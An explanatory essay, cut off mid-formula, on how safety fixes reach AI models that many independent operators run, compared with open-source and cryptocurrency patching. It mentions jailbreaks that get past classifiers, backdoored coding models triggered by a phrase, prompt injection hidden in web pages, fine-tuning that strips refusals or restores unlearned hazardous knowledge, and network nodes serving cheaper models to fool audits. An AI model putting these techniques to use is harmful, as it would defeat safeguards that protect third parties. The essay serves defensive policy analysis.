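# Who can patch a safety flaw when no single operator controls inference

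## What it takes to fix a model that is already in use

A safety flaw in an AI model is any fault that makes the model cause harm or help someone else cause it. Developers look for these flaws before release, but they and others keep finding more afterwards, when millions of people may already be using the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can change it overnight for every user, but when thousands of people hold their own copies, each of them can choose whether to install a fix.

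A language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that together turn an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and the operator is the person or organisation that runs it and decides which version to run. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, and it can be very cheap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites one fine-tuning run that reportedly cost about $10,000.

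Developers also use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon. Many commercial products add a second defence outside the weights, called classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past these defences. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained refusals with them, but has to set up any classifiers separately and may not bother.

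### The six steps

A fix goes through six steps. Someone finds the flaw and reports it to a person who can act on it. Someone builds a patch, meaning a change to the weights, the software or the surrounding filters that removes or reduces the flaw. The patch then has to reach the operators, and each operator has to install it. Last, someone checks that the operators are running the patched version and, if they have the power, makes any who aren't switch to it.

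Any step in fixing a deployed model can fail even if the others succeed. A researcher may find a flaw and have nobody to report it to. A developer may publish a patch on a website that most operators never visit. An operator may install an update, dislike it and go back to the old version.

If no patch exists, or if building one would take too long, operators can withdraw the model, which means they stop running it. Withdrawal saves the work of building a patch but little else, because someone still has to tell every operator, every operator has to comply, and someone has to check that they have stopped.

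### One operator: the shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5, which had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A flaw then went through all six steps in about three weeks, with a withdrawal in the middle.

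Amazon researchers found the flaw when they prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their report reached the US government, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control rules. The United States had applied these rules to AI chips but, as Lawfare noted, never to a model. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that the directive required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the country, could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) dates the shutdown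 to late that same evening. Anthropic's other models kept running.

Only the reporting step went badly. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company has since opened a programme for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks of Fable 5, and has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Without an agreed scale in June, the government and the company had no common way to decide whether this finding justified a recall.

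The patch was a new classifier outside the model. Anthropic reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and, after telling the user, passes the blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, with the government's approval. Even here, Anthropic had to re-enable the model separately on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft after restoring its own products.

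The severity of the flaw is still in dispute. Anthropic says that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company was testing its own product, but if the result is right, the shutdown removed very little capability from the world, because the other models stayed available throughout.

Arguably, the switch worked in this episode. Withdrawal took hours and the patch took under three weeks, after which no user could stay on the unpatched version. Bengio and colleagues had pointed out in February that whoever hosts a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas the developer of a downloadable model cannot guarantee that users will adopt the fix.

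Europeans mostly read the shutdown the other way. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) treated it as the arrival of a long-discussed "kill switch", which it defines as the immediate and controlled remote suspension of all or part of a system or service. It cited Adobe's 2019 suspension of services in Venezuela after an American executive order, and warned that hosting data and computing power on French soil would not prevent a cut-off of American services. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Fortune (2026) that Europeans had never before felt what it is to be on "the side that actually has to face the kill switch". *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reported that the shutdown was still increasing Europe's desire for its own AI in October.

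Both readings are correct, and they describe the same mechanism. Anthropic publicly objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak, but recalled it anyway. The power to recall a model therefore belongs to the operator and to anyone who can order the operator to use it.

One way to escape that dependence is to hold the weights yourself. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and, Lawfare reports, advertised it with a promise of access without borders. The shutdown is unlikely to have prompted a release so soon afterward, but it showed why that promise would appeal to users. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) counts this independence among the real benefits of published weights, because nobody can take the model away from a user who has the hardware to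 run it. That independence also means a user can't be forced to install a patch.

### Three settings without a single switch

Anyone can download and run open weights, and each person who does so becomes an operator. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old file still works. Registries, the sites that host models for download, can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues think deletion is a significant barrier for casual users but a weak one for determined users, who can find the file elsewhere. The patch is also harder to build. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models have no simple and robust equivalent of a software patch, and that nobody can enforce an output filter on a model that runs on someone else's machine.

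Many users of open-weight models send their requests to a third-party host instead of downloading the weights, because large models need expensive hardware. This adds an operator that the developer does not control. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that the model's name on such a service is only a claim. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) says a host might save money by serving a cheaper model, a heavily compressed one or an older version under that name. The older version is the worrying case for anyone relying on a safety fix, since it may lack the patch.

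A peer-to-peer inference network runs models on many machines, called nodes, that belong to different owners. In some networks every node runs a whole model, while in others a node holds only a shard, a part of the weights that can't run inference without the rest. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes a network of whole-model nodes, with an early live version named BeeNet. The user specifies a model with each request. A gateway, which matches requests to machines, signs a record of the job that includes a digest of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the weights change. The owner's machine then does the work, and random audits afterwards test whether it ran the model specified in the record. A patched model would have a new digest, so for the fix to take effect, users would have to request the new digest, owners would have to load the new weights,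 and the gateway would have to stop accepting jobs for the old ones. Any of these parties can delay the fix, and the audits can't help until the record specifies the patched version, because a node that runs the flawed version as specified passes.

Token-paid markets such as Bittensor add a payment rule. Nodes called miners answer requests, nodes called validators score the answers, and the network pays out its own cryptocurrency token according to the scores. Lin and Zhang observe that volunteer computing projects paid nothing, so volunteers had no motive to cheat, whereas a paid worker can save money by passing off a smaller model as the one requested. Their own network pays in credits, holds back a worker's earnings for some days, and confiscates them if an audit confirms cheating.

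A token-paid market could use its payments in the same way to enforce a patch, provided that validators check for it, but those payments could also discourage miners from installing one. For example, a refusal update changes which requests a model declines. If validators score a refusal as a failed answer, a miner who installs the update and turns down some requests will earn less than a competitor who stayed on the old version.

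### Who is harmed, and who wants the fix

Whether operators install a patch depends on the setting and on the flaw it repairs. It matters who the flaw harms and whether the operator wants it fixed.

A security flaw exposes the person running the model to attack. Zingg and colleagues describe outsiders who redistribute a malicious version of a model, or who post poisoned text on websites that developers scrape for training data. Planting a hidden behaviour often takes only a few poisoned documents. Suppose a small firm downloads a tampered coding model that writes sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, and then adds a vulnerability that an intruder can exploit. Because the firm is the victim, it has every reason to install a clean version the day it hears of the problem, so the difficulty is making sure the firm is told.

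A misuse flaw lets a willing user get harmful help from the model. The Fable 5 jailbreak is an example, though a mild one if Anthropic is right. The people at risk are third parties whose systems someone might attack. Anthropic had received a government directive and had good reason to want the flaw fixed, but a user seeking exploit code had none. When a company runs the model, that user has little say in whether it is fixed. With downloaded weights, the user and the operator are often the same person, and the potential victims have no access to the machine. Such an operator can ignore a refusal update or, as Bengio and colleagues note of malicious actors, fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model. Many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, so the concern is a motivated minority.

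A model can make harmful errors in ordinary use, without an attacker or any ill intent. For example, a clinic's assistant might hallucinate, or invent, the wrong dose of a drug and state it with complete confidence, and a nurse might believe it. The error harms the patient first and then the clinic, so the clinic wants the fix. But it will also want to know what else the update changes and whether it has to test the whole system again. Those questions are reasonable, since Anthropic's patch for a rare misuse flaw began to block harmless coding work. Operators probably delay patches for errors like the clinic's more often than they refuse them.

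The same flaw can be of a different kind depending on who exploits it. A user who types a jailbreak into a chat window is exploiting a misuse flaw. If a stranger hides the same words in a web page and an AI agent reads them while working for its owner, the attack is on the owner, who will want the flaw fixed.

In the table below, "developer" means whoever trained and published the model.

| Step | Single operator | Downloaded open weights | Peer-to-peer network | Token-paid market |
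|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | The operator, which can study its users' traffic; outside testers | Anyone with the weights; the developer cannot see how people use their copies | Anyone with the weights; node owners, where they can read the requests they serve | Anyone with the weights; miners and validators |
| Report it | Finder to operator | Finder to developer, host or registry | Finder to developer and to the network's maintainers | Finder to developer and to whoever sets the scoring rules |
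| Build the patch | The operator | The developer, or anyone able to fine-tune the model | The developer for the weights; maintainers for the network's software | The developer or miners for the model; rule-setters for the scoring |
| Distribute it | The operator, with any cloud companies that resell the model | The developer, through a registry | The developer and maintainers, by publishing and listing the new version | The developer, through a registry; rule-setters, by announcing a new requirement |
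| Install it | The operator, once for all users | Each downloader and each third-party host | Each node owner | Each miner |
| Check or enforce | The operator; a government able to give it orders | Nobody for private copies; customers can probe a host | Gateways and auditors, where the network has them | Validators, through scores and pay |

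## How security patches spread through open-source software

Open-source software is code that anyone can download, run and change. Its developers don't control the machines it runs on, so they have spent decades working out how to get fixes to those machines. The system they built works well for most users but still leaves many machines unpatched.

Some estimates put PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, on more than 70% of websites (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). In October 2026, its developers had to rush out an emergency fix.

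### From a private report to an installed fix

A researcher who finds a security flaw normally reports it privately to the project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, and keeps it secret until they have a fixed version. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) asks maintainers to acknowledge a report within a few days. Assessing it can take weeks, because many maintainers work on the project in their spare time. A reporter who hears nothing may lose patience and publish the flaw.

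The maintainers write the fix in private too, because attackers who saw the change could work out the flaw before anyone had the update. Secrecy makes the work harder because GitHub, a site that hosts many projects' code, doesn't run a project's automated tests in its private workspaces, so maintainers have to run the tests themselves.

Large projects often add an embargo. The maintainers send the fix early to the companies that package or host the software, and everyone agrees to publish it at the same time. The slowest company can delay publication, and any company can break the agreement.

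Maintainers can also request a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a number in a public catalogue of flaws. Linux distributors and company security teams can use it to confirm they are referring to the same flaw. Requests made through GitHub currently take weeks, so the PHP Foundation advises maintainers never to delay a fix while waiting for an identifier.

On release day the maintainers publish the fixed version first and then an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions. The Foundation wants the advisory to follow within minutes or hours, because anyone can compare the new version with the old one and find what changed. Some maintainers fix a flaw silently and publish no advisory, so users have no reason to update quickly.

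Composer, the standard program for installing PHP packages, by default won't select a version that an advisory lists as vulnerable. It gets its list of advisories from Packagist, the PHP registry, which waits for GitHub to review each one, and the review takes days or weeks. Maintainers can avoid this wait by submitting the advisory to a second list that Packagist also uses. Errors in advisories spread through the same system. In April 2026 GitHub changed the version numbers in an advisory for PHPUnit, a testing tool, and overnight people could no longer install any older version, including a series that had never had the flaw.

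Registries mainly control new installations. A project that already lists the vulnerable version in its lock file, a record of the exact versions it uses, can keep installing it, although Composer's audit command will flag the problem. PyPI, the main Python registry, has the same limit. It can quarantine a suspect project so that users can't easily install it (PyPI, 2024). In late 2024 it removed four versions of the Ultralytics library after attackers compromised the project's publishing process (PyPI, 2024), but anyone who had already installed one of those versions still had it.

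Many operators get their software from a distribution such as Debian or Ubuntu rather than from a registry. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), a security engineer at the PHP Foundation explains that the project publishes source code and others turn it into installable packages. A fix therefore has to pass through Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and the official Docker images (ready-made bundles of software), and then through the images other people have built on those. It can also reach one channel before another. Debian's *CVE-2026-7260*, a tracking page for a flaw that can crash PHP, lists the fixed version in the security channel and a vulnerable version in the regular archive for the same Debian release, so a machine that installs only from the regular archive doesn't get the fix.

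Other software may also contain the flawed code, sometimes without its developers' knowledge. The best-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that became public in December 2021. James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google found that more than 80% of the affected Java packages used Log4j only through another package. The maintainers of those packages often had to wait for someone else to update first.

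A patch reaches the person who runs the machine last. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of PHP's emergency release, operators were still finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to confirm that they had it.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The fault behind that release was at least two years old. In 2024 the PHP project had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own memory if a request hit the memory limit at exactly the wrong moment. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team drew up several fixes, but each one risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers or forcing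 changes to many third-party extensions. The work stalled and restarted for months because the team decided by consensus and could not agree, only a few people understood that part of the code, and nobody knew how to exploit the fault.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. That flaw and a related one later became known as PHP2Shell.

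The release came 71 days after Calif's report. Part of that time was spent finding every place in the code where the same mistake could occur. The security team was also working through a large number of reports, which AI tools had made easier to produce. More than 100 of those received since 1 July were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team group and check reports, but a person makes each decision and works on each patch.

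Meanwhile, close to 100 vendors were preparing under the embargo, according to a PHP Foundation board member quoted in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026). The team helped coordinate fixes for old versions that PHP no longer supports. It also worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could block attacks on sites that were slow to patch.

The CVE numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but could not publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix. At 07:41 that morning, Chainguard, a company with early access, published its own fixed images. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for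 it.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild and that disclosure rules allow an early release in that case. The board member, Nils Adermann, replied that people had been trying to break in but nobody had confirmed a success. Barnes agrees with Adermann because somebody is always probing, so no embargo could last if attempts alone justified an early release.

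Evidence that Amazon published later supports part of each account. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried the exploit on one of its honeypots (decoy servers) on 17 October. More attempts followed from 02:00 UTC on release day, hours before Chainguard published. Amazon could not say whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real server. Attackers therefore had information before the patch, as Lorenc argued, but no one has shown that they had a working attack.

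Lorenc also reports that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard only that something was coming in PHP. That night, he says, the company found the flaw with its own tools and a leading AI model, using a basic prompt. If a vague hint and one evening are enough to find a flaw, maintainers can no longer count on an embargo to keep it secret for the ten weeks that this fix took.

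Operators took hundreds of websites offline on release day as a precaution, because many people expected attackers with AI to exploit the flaw before sites were updated. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the patches appeared. Most of this activity seems to have been attempts rather than successful break-ins. A researcher's honeypot recorded the first confirmed success within days, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of break-ins by late October. In the most serious known case, an apparently AI-assisted campaign took control of 25 servers, according to the security company Dream, quoted by Tsai. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) counts 24 firewalls across four countries.

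By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security field had overreacted. The damage was smaller than people feared, but fast patching may be only part of the reason. Tsai passes on one explanation from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, that the attacker has to hit the same slot on the server repeatedly, which is feasible on a quiet test machine but hard on a busy website, where other visitors' requests keep changing the order. A flaw with the same leak that was easier to exploit might have done much more damage.

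On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Everyone who had updated in October had to update again.

### How long vulnerable copies survive

Heartbleed is one of the best-measured cases. This flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites used, let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory. In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly, beginning two days after the flaw was announced. They estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were initially vulnerable. Two days after the announcement, 11% were still vulnerable. The figure levelled off after about two weeks and was still 3% almost two months after the announcement. In January 2017, Shodan, a search engine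 for internet-connected devices, found almost 200,000 services that were still vulnerable.

Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether a warning would help. About three weeks after the announcement, they emailed the network operators responsible for a random half of the machines that were still vulnerable. Within roughly a week, operators had patched 39.5% of the machines in that group, compared with 26.8% in the group that had not yet been warned. At least some of the slower operators were willing to update but didn't know they needed to.

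Downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions also continued long after safe ones were available. Sonatype, the company that runs the main Java registry, reported in 2024 that vulnerable versions still made up 13% of Log4j downloads, three years after the Log4Shell flaw became public. This figure doesn't measure how many machines run a vulnerable version, because one automated system can download the same file thousands of times.

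Patches appear to reach PHP systems even more slowly. Greig cites an analysis by VirusTotal, a Google-owned security service, that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15%, were running versions that the PHP project no longer updates. Only 85,000 had the newest release available just before the emergency. The analysis covered what was visible from outside, and many of the servers may not have been exploitable. Cisco's security research group, Talos, estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

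A simple model separates slow operators from those who never update:

u(t) = r + (1 − r)e^(−t/T)

Here u(t) is the share of installations still unpatched t days after the release, r is the share that never updates, T is the typical delay in days among the rest, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. On release day nobody has the patch, so u is 1. The operators who do update then do so at a steady rate, and about 37% of them are still unpatched after T days.

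As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 10,000 installations, a fifth of them never update, and the typical delay is 30 days. After 90 days the formula gives 0.2 + 0.8 × e^(−3), or about 0.24, so about 2,400 installations remain unpatched, including the 2,000 that never update. The table compares two ways to reduce this number, with results rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Illustrative case | Unpatched after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
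|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.2, T = 30 days | 8,300 | 4,900 | 2,400 |
| Updates twice as fast: r = 0.2, T = 15 days | 7,000 | 3,100 | 2,000 |
| Half as many never update: r = 0.1, T = 30 days | 8,100 | 4,300 | 1,400 |

Faster updates protect far more machines in the first month. After three months, most of the willing operators have updated anyway, and persuading some of the others to update helps more. If r is 0.5, in line with the Talos estimate, about 5,200 of the 10,000 installations remain unpatched after 90 days, and doubling the update speed only lowers that to about 5,000.

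Scans of popular sites after Heartbleed roughly fit this curve if T is only a day or two and r is between 5% and 13%. But operators don't actually update at a steady rate, and r isn't fixed, because warnings can reach stragglers and old machines eventually break. The model also counts every installation equally, even though an attacker may care about only one.

### Emergency updates when no one is in charge

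Websites can update one at a time, but cryptocurrencies are harder to patch because thousands of independent operators share a single ledger and have to agree on what it contains. If only some of them change their software, the network can fork into groups that follow different versions of the ledger.

Bitcoin came close to a disaster of this kind in September 2018. Bitcoin miners, unlike those in a model market, gather transactions into blocks, add the blocks to the ledger and earn new coins for doing so. The main Bitcoin software had stopped checking whether a transaction inside a block spent the same coins twice. *CVE-2018-17144 Full Disclosure* (Bitcoin Core, 2018) says the flaw was reported on 17 September as a way to crash other people's nodes. Within hours, a developer realised that in recent versions a miner could also use it to create bitcoins out of nothing.

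The developers published a fixed version the next day and mentioned only the crash, a practice called quiet disclosure. This gave operators a true and urgent reason to update without telling attackers about the more valuable way to exploit the flaw. The secrecy could work only briefly, since the code was public and anyone could study the change. On 20 September, after someone else had independently found the full flaw, the developers disclosed it. They believed that more than half of Bitcoin's mining power had already updated.

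The halfway mark mattered because nodes follow the valid chain of blocks with the most computing work behind it. If an attacker had added a block with counterfeit coins, updated miners would have rejected it and built on the block before it. Once they had most of the mining power, their chain would eventually have had more work behind it, and even nodes running the old software would have switched to it. A majority of updated miners therefore protected the nodes that hadn't updated, though the chain could still have split temporarily. Patching some websites doesn't protect the unpatched ones in this way.

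Miners also had money at stake. The reward for a block was then 12.5 bitcoins, and a miner who built on the losing side of a fork would have lost it. All miners stood to lose more if counterfeiting destroyed trust in bitcoin.

Solana, another cryptocurrency network, counts votes instead of computing work. Its validators (again different from those of a model market) vote on each block in proportion to their stake, the tokens that they or their supporters have committed. A block becomes final only when validators with two-thirds of the stake agree. In August 2024 the Solana Foundation used this threshold to time a disclosure. It contacted validators privately, gave them a patch and announced the flaw only after those with about 70% of the stake had installed it, as the validator operator Laine recounted at the time.

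Calling operators privately is easier when a few of them hold much of the stake. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) cites Fidelity research that found roughly 20 validator identities held more than a third of the stake. But if those 20 ignored a patch that changed the rules, the rest could not finalise any blocks.

In late November 2026, Anza, the company that maintains Solana's Agave software, publicly told every operator on the main network to install version 4.4.2, adding "Don't wait, upgrade now" (Rivas, 2026, *Solana News*). Anza said the network was running normally. The exact problem behind the notice remained unclear, and about a day later there was still no verified count of how many operators had upgraded.

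Three weeks earlier, on 5 November, Anza had given validators about a day to install version 4.4.1, according to 蕃新聞's *Anza籲Solana驗證者升級Agave 4.4.1 未更新節點6日晚恐遭分叉出網* (2026). The update prepared nodes for new rules on how much data a program counts as loading. Nodes that applied the old rules would disagree with the others about which blocks were valid, so any node still on the old version at a fixed point the next day would be forked off the network, and its owner would stop earning rewards. None of the reports that 蕃新聞 drew on linked the update to a security flaw.

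A security patch that doesn't change the rules has no such deadline. An operator who ignores it can keep voting and earning until somebody attacks. Some operators delay even when there is a deadline. EconoTimes' *Oct. 20 Snapshot Flags 151 Solana Validators Ahead of Alpenglow* (2026) counted 151 validators, with 20.3% of the stake, that were not yet ready for a planned change to the network. Maintainers of a small network may also be able to stop it, as Bittensor's did during a theft in 2024.

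### What software patching depends on

Maintainers can usually fix a flaw with a small change that they can test. Zingg and colleagues point out that people designed code to be read and edited, and that a developer can easily build the same program from the same source every time. PHP's fix was harder than most, but the developers could still search for each place the mistake occurred and write a test to catch it if it returned. Nobody can read a language model's weights this way, and Zingg and colleagues think a robust fix would probably require retraining.

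Next, the fix needs a channel that reaches the installed copies. Debian's security channel and Composer's warnings work well for the operators who use them. The channel also has to keep working for as long as the software is in use. Hundreds of thousands of servers run PHP versions that the project has stopped updating, and their operators have to hope a distributor will supply a fix.

Finally, the person who installs the patch has to gain from it. A website owner who updates PHP protects their own site, and a Bitcoin miner who updated in 2018 protected their own income. Someone who replaced a model file that ran hidden malicious code when opened would also be protecting themselves. Even with these motives, many operators took months to update or never did. An update that changes what a model refuses may offer no such motive.

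## What a safety patch to a model consists of

PHP's maintainers could fix their flaw by editing code, and everyone who installed the new version got the same edit. The developer of a language model can choose between several kinds of patch. It can train new weights, publish a small file that alters the existing weights, change the instructions the model receives before each conversation, or filter the model's inputs or outputs. The choice determines how long the patch takes to build, what else it breaks and how easily an operator can run the model without it.

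### The forms a patch can take

Retraining is the most thorough option and by far the most expensive. The developer trains the model again from the beginning, leaves out whatever caused the flaw, and publishes a complete new set of weights.

Further fine-tuning costs far less, but the developer usually still publishes a complete set of weights. Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove a piece of knowledge from the model, whereas refusal training only teaches the model not to share it.

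An adapter is a small file of weight changes that an operator loads on top of a model and can remove. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores each change as two thin matrices whose product is full-sized.

A system prompt is text that the operator puts at the start of every conversation, such as an instruction to refuse certain requests. A developer can recommend a new one with almost no effort. A filter is a separate program around the model, like the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5.

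*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that is between an adapter and a system prompt. The patch is a learned prefix of 50 vectors placed before the user's words. Training sets the numbers in these vectors directly, so they don't have to correspond to real words. The researchers first trained the prefix to make the flawed model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to make it favour those answers over its own.

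For Llama-2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, each vector in the prefix has 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch has about 200,000. At two bytes per number, it takes up 0.4 megabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for the larger of the two LoRA adapters tested and more than 13 gigabytes for the model. The prefix reduced the model's toxicity score by 69% and the larger adapter by 73%, while a plain instruction to generate safe responses barely helped. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5% and the adapter by 24%, though an operator can avoid most of that slowdown by merging the adapter permanently into the weights.

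Small patches don't combine easily. The toxicity prefix alone reduced the model's toxic rate from 100% to 43%, but averaging it with a second prefix trained against gender bias brought the rate back to 100%. Training one prefix on both problems in turn gave a toxic rate of 58%. A developer who finds a second flaw may therefore have to rebuild the first patch too. Arif and colleagues see their prefixes as a stopgap between major releases, which would still need full safety training.

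| Form of patch | What the developer ships | Main cost | How a downloader can leave it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A complete new set of weights | A new training run, then testing from scratch | Keep the old weights |
| Further fine-tuning | Usually a complete set of weights | A short training run and testing | Keep the old weights, or fine-tune the new ones again |
| Adapter | A small file of weight changes | Minutes to hours of computing, and testing | Don't load it |
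| Learned prefix | A very small file of vectors | Hours of computing, and access to a safer model to imitate | Don't load it |
| System prompt | A few lines of text | Almost nothing | Delete or replace the text |
| Filter | A separate program or model | Building it, then running it on every request | Don't run it |

Anyone who has the old weights can run them without any of these patches. Someone downloading the model for the first time gets a fine-tuning fix automatically if the developer has replaced the old file, but has to know that an adapter, prompt or filter exists and set it up.

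### Why a flaw is hard to locate

Researchers have tried to repair models by finding the component responsible for a behaviour and editing only that component. The edits often work, but a successful edit doesn't show that the behaviour was located there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, demonstrated this with truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. The model has 1,024 attention heads, small units that carry information between parts of a text. An earlier method picked out the 16 heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adjusting those heads made the model more truthful, while adjusting 16 random heads in the same way had much less effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads controlled truthfulness.

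But the earlier method used a fairly crude adjustment. When Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, the random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both did about as well as aligning the full model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked just as well, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly found that whether an edit to a simple fact succeeded was essentially unrelated to where a standard tracing method had located that fact. Both studies used models with at most a few billion weights, and neither looked at refusals, so a safety flaw could be easier to locate.

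If the results carry over, a developer can suppress a behaviour by editing any one of many places in the model, but has no single faulty part to replace. An edit that blocks one route to a harmful answer may leave others open. A developer can't work out all of an edit's effects by inspecting it, so the only practical check is to run the patched model and look at its answers.

### Whether only retraining removes a flaw

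Zingg and colleagues favour retraining because they think nothing else can make a developer certain that a vulnerability is gone. They write that cheaper methods sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect.

There is good evidence that unlearning and safety fine-tuning are unreliable. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model that had undergone unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. The survey also reports the conclusion that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

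*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found a bigger difference between refusal training and unlearning. Models with refusal-style safety training recovered the material they were supposed to have forgotten almost completely within a few steps of fine-tuning on text with the same sentence structure, while unlearned models recovered less of it. The test used a benchmark of made-up facts about fictional authors, which may be easier to erase than knowledge of biology or hacking that appears throughout the training data.

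In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), no method for removing hazardous biology knowledge withstood fine-tuning, including the new one the paper proposes. After 200 training steps of eight passages each, models recovered nearly all their performance on a test of that knowledge. With the older methods, even training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored it. An operator could therefore undo a patch by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose.

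It is less clear that retraining would provide certainty. If the flaw comes from a few poisoned documents and the developer knows which ones, a model trained without them can't have learned it from them. But most misuse flaws have no such source. A model that can help with a cyberattack has learned about computers from vast amounts of ordinary text, and the developer would have to decide how much of it to filter out before training. Zingg and colleagues concede that a model can produce unsafe answers even if its data and training were safe, so it may be impossible to patch a model to give only safe answers. A new training run also produces different weights, which may have flaws of their own.

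Retraining can therefore remove a known cause of a flaw, but it can't guarantee how the new model will behave. Methods that take less compute may still be good enough for an operator who wants the fix. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that whoever controls the weights can store the unlearning update and add it again after each round of fine-tuning, with little extra compute. This doesn't stop an operator from deliberately restoring the dangerous knowledge.

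### The Safety Direction Adapter, step by step

Many operators run a derivative of a developer's model that someone else has fine-tuned, for coding or for another language, say, and the fine-tuning may have weakened its refusals. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, proposes a patch for these derivatives. Han and Takahashi make one adapter for each base model and load the same file on every derivative of it.

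The method begins with contrast prompts, two collections of requests, one harmful and one harmless. The version that produced the main results uses roughly 6,000 prompts from public safety and capability tests.

Next they extract a direction from the aligned base model, which is the original developer's version with its safety training intact. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The researchers record this state just before the model starts answering. They average the states for the harmful prompts and subtract the average for the harmless ones. The difference, v, is a direction that separates the two kinds of prompt inside the model. They compute v for each layer and scale it to a length of one.

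Then they turn the direction into a change to the weights:

ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

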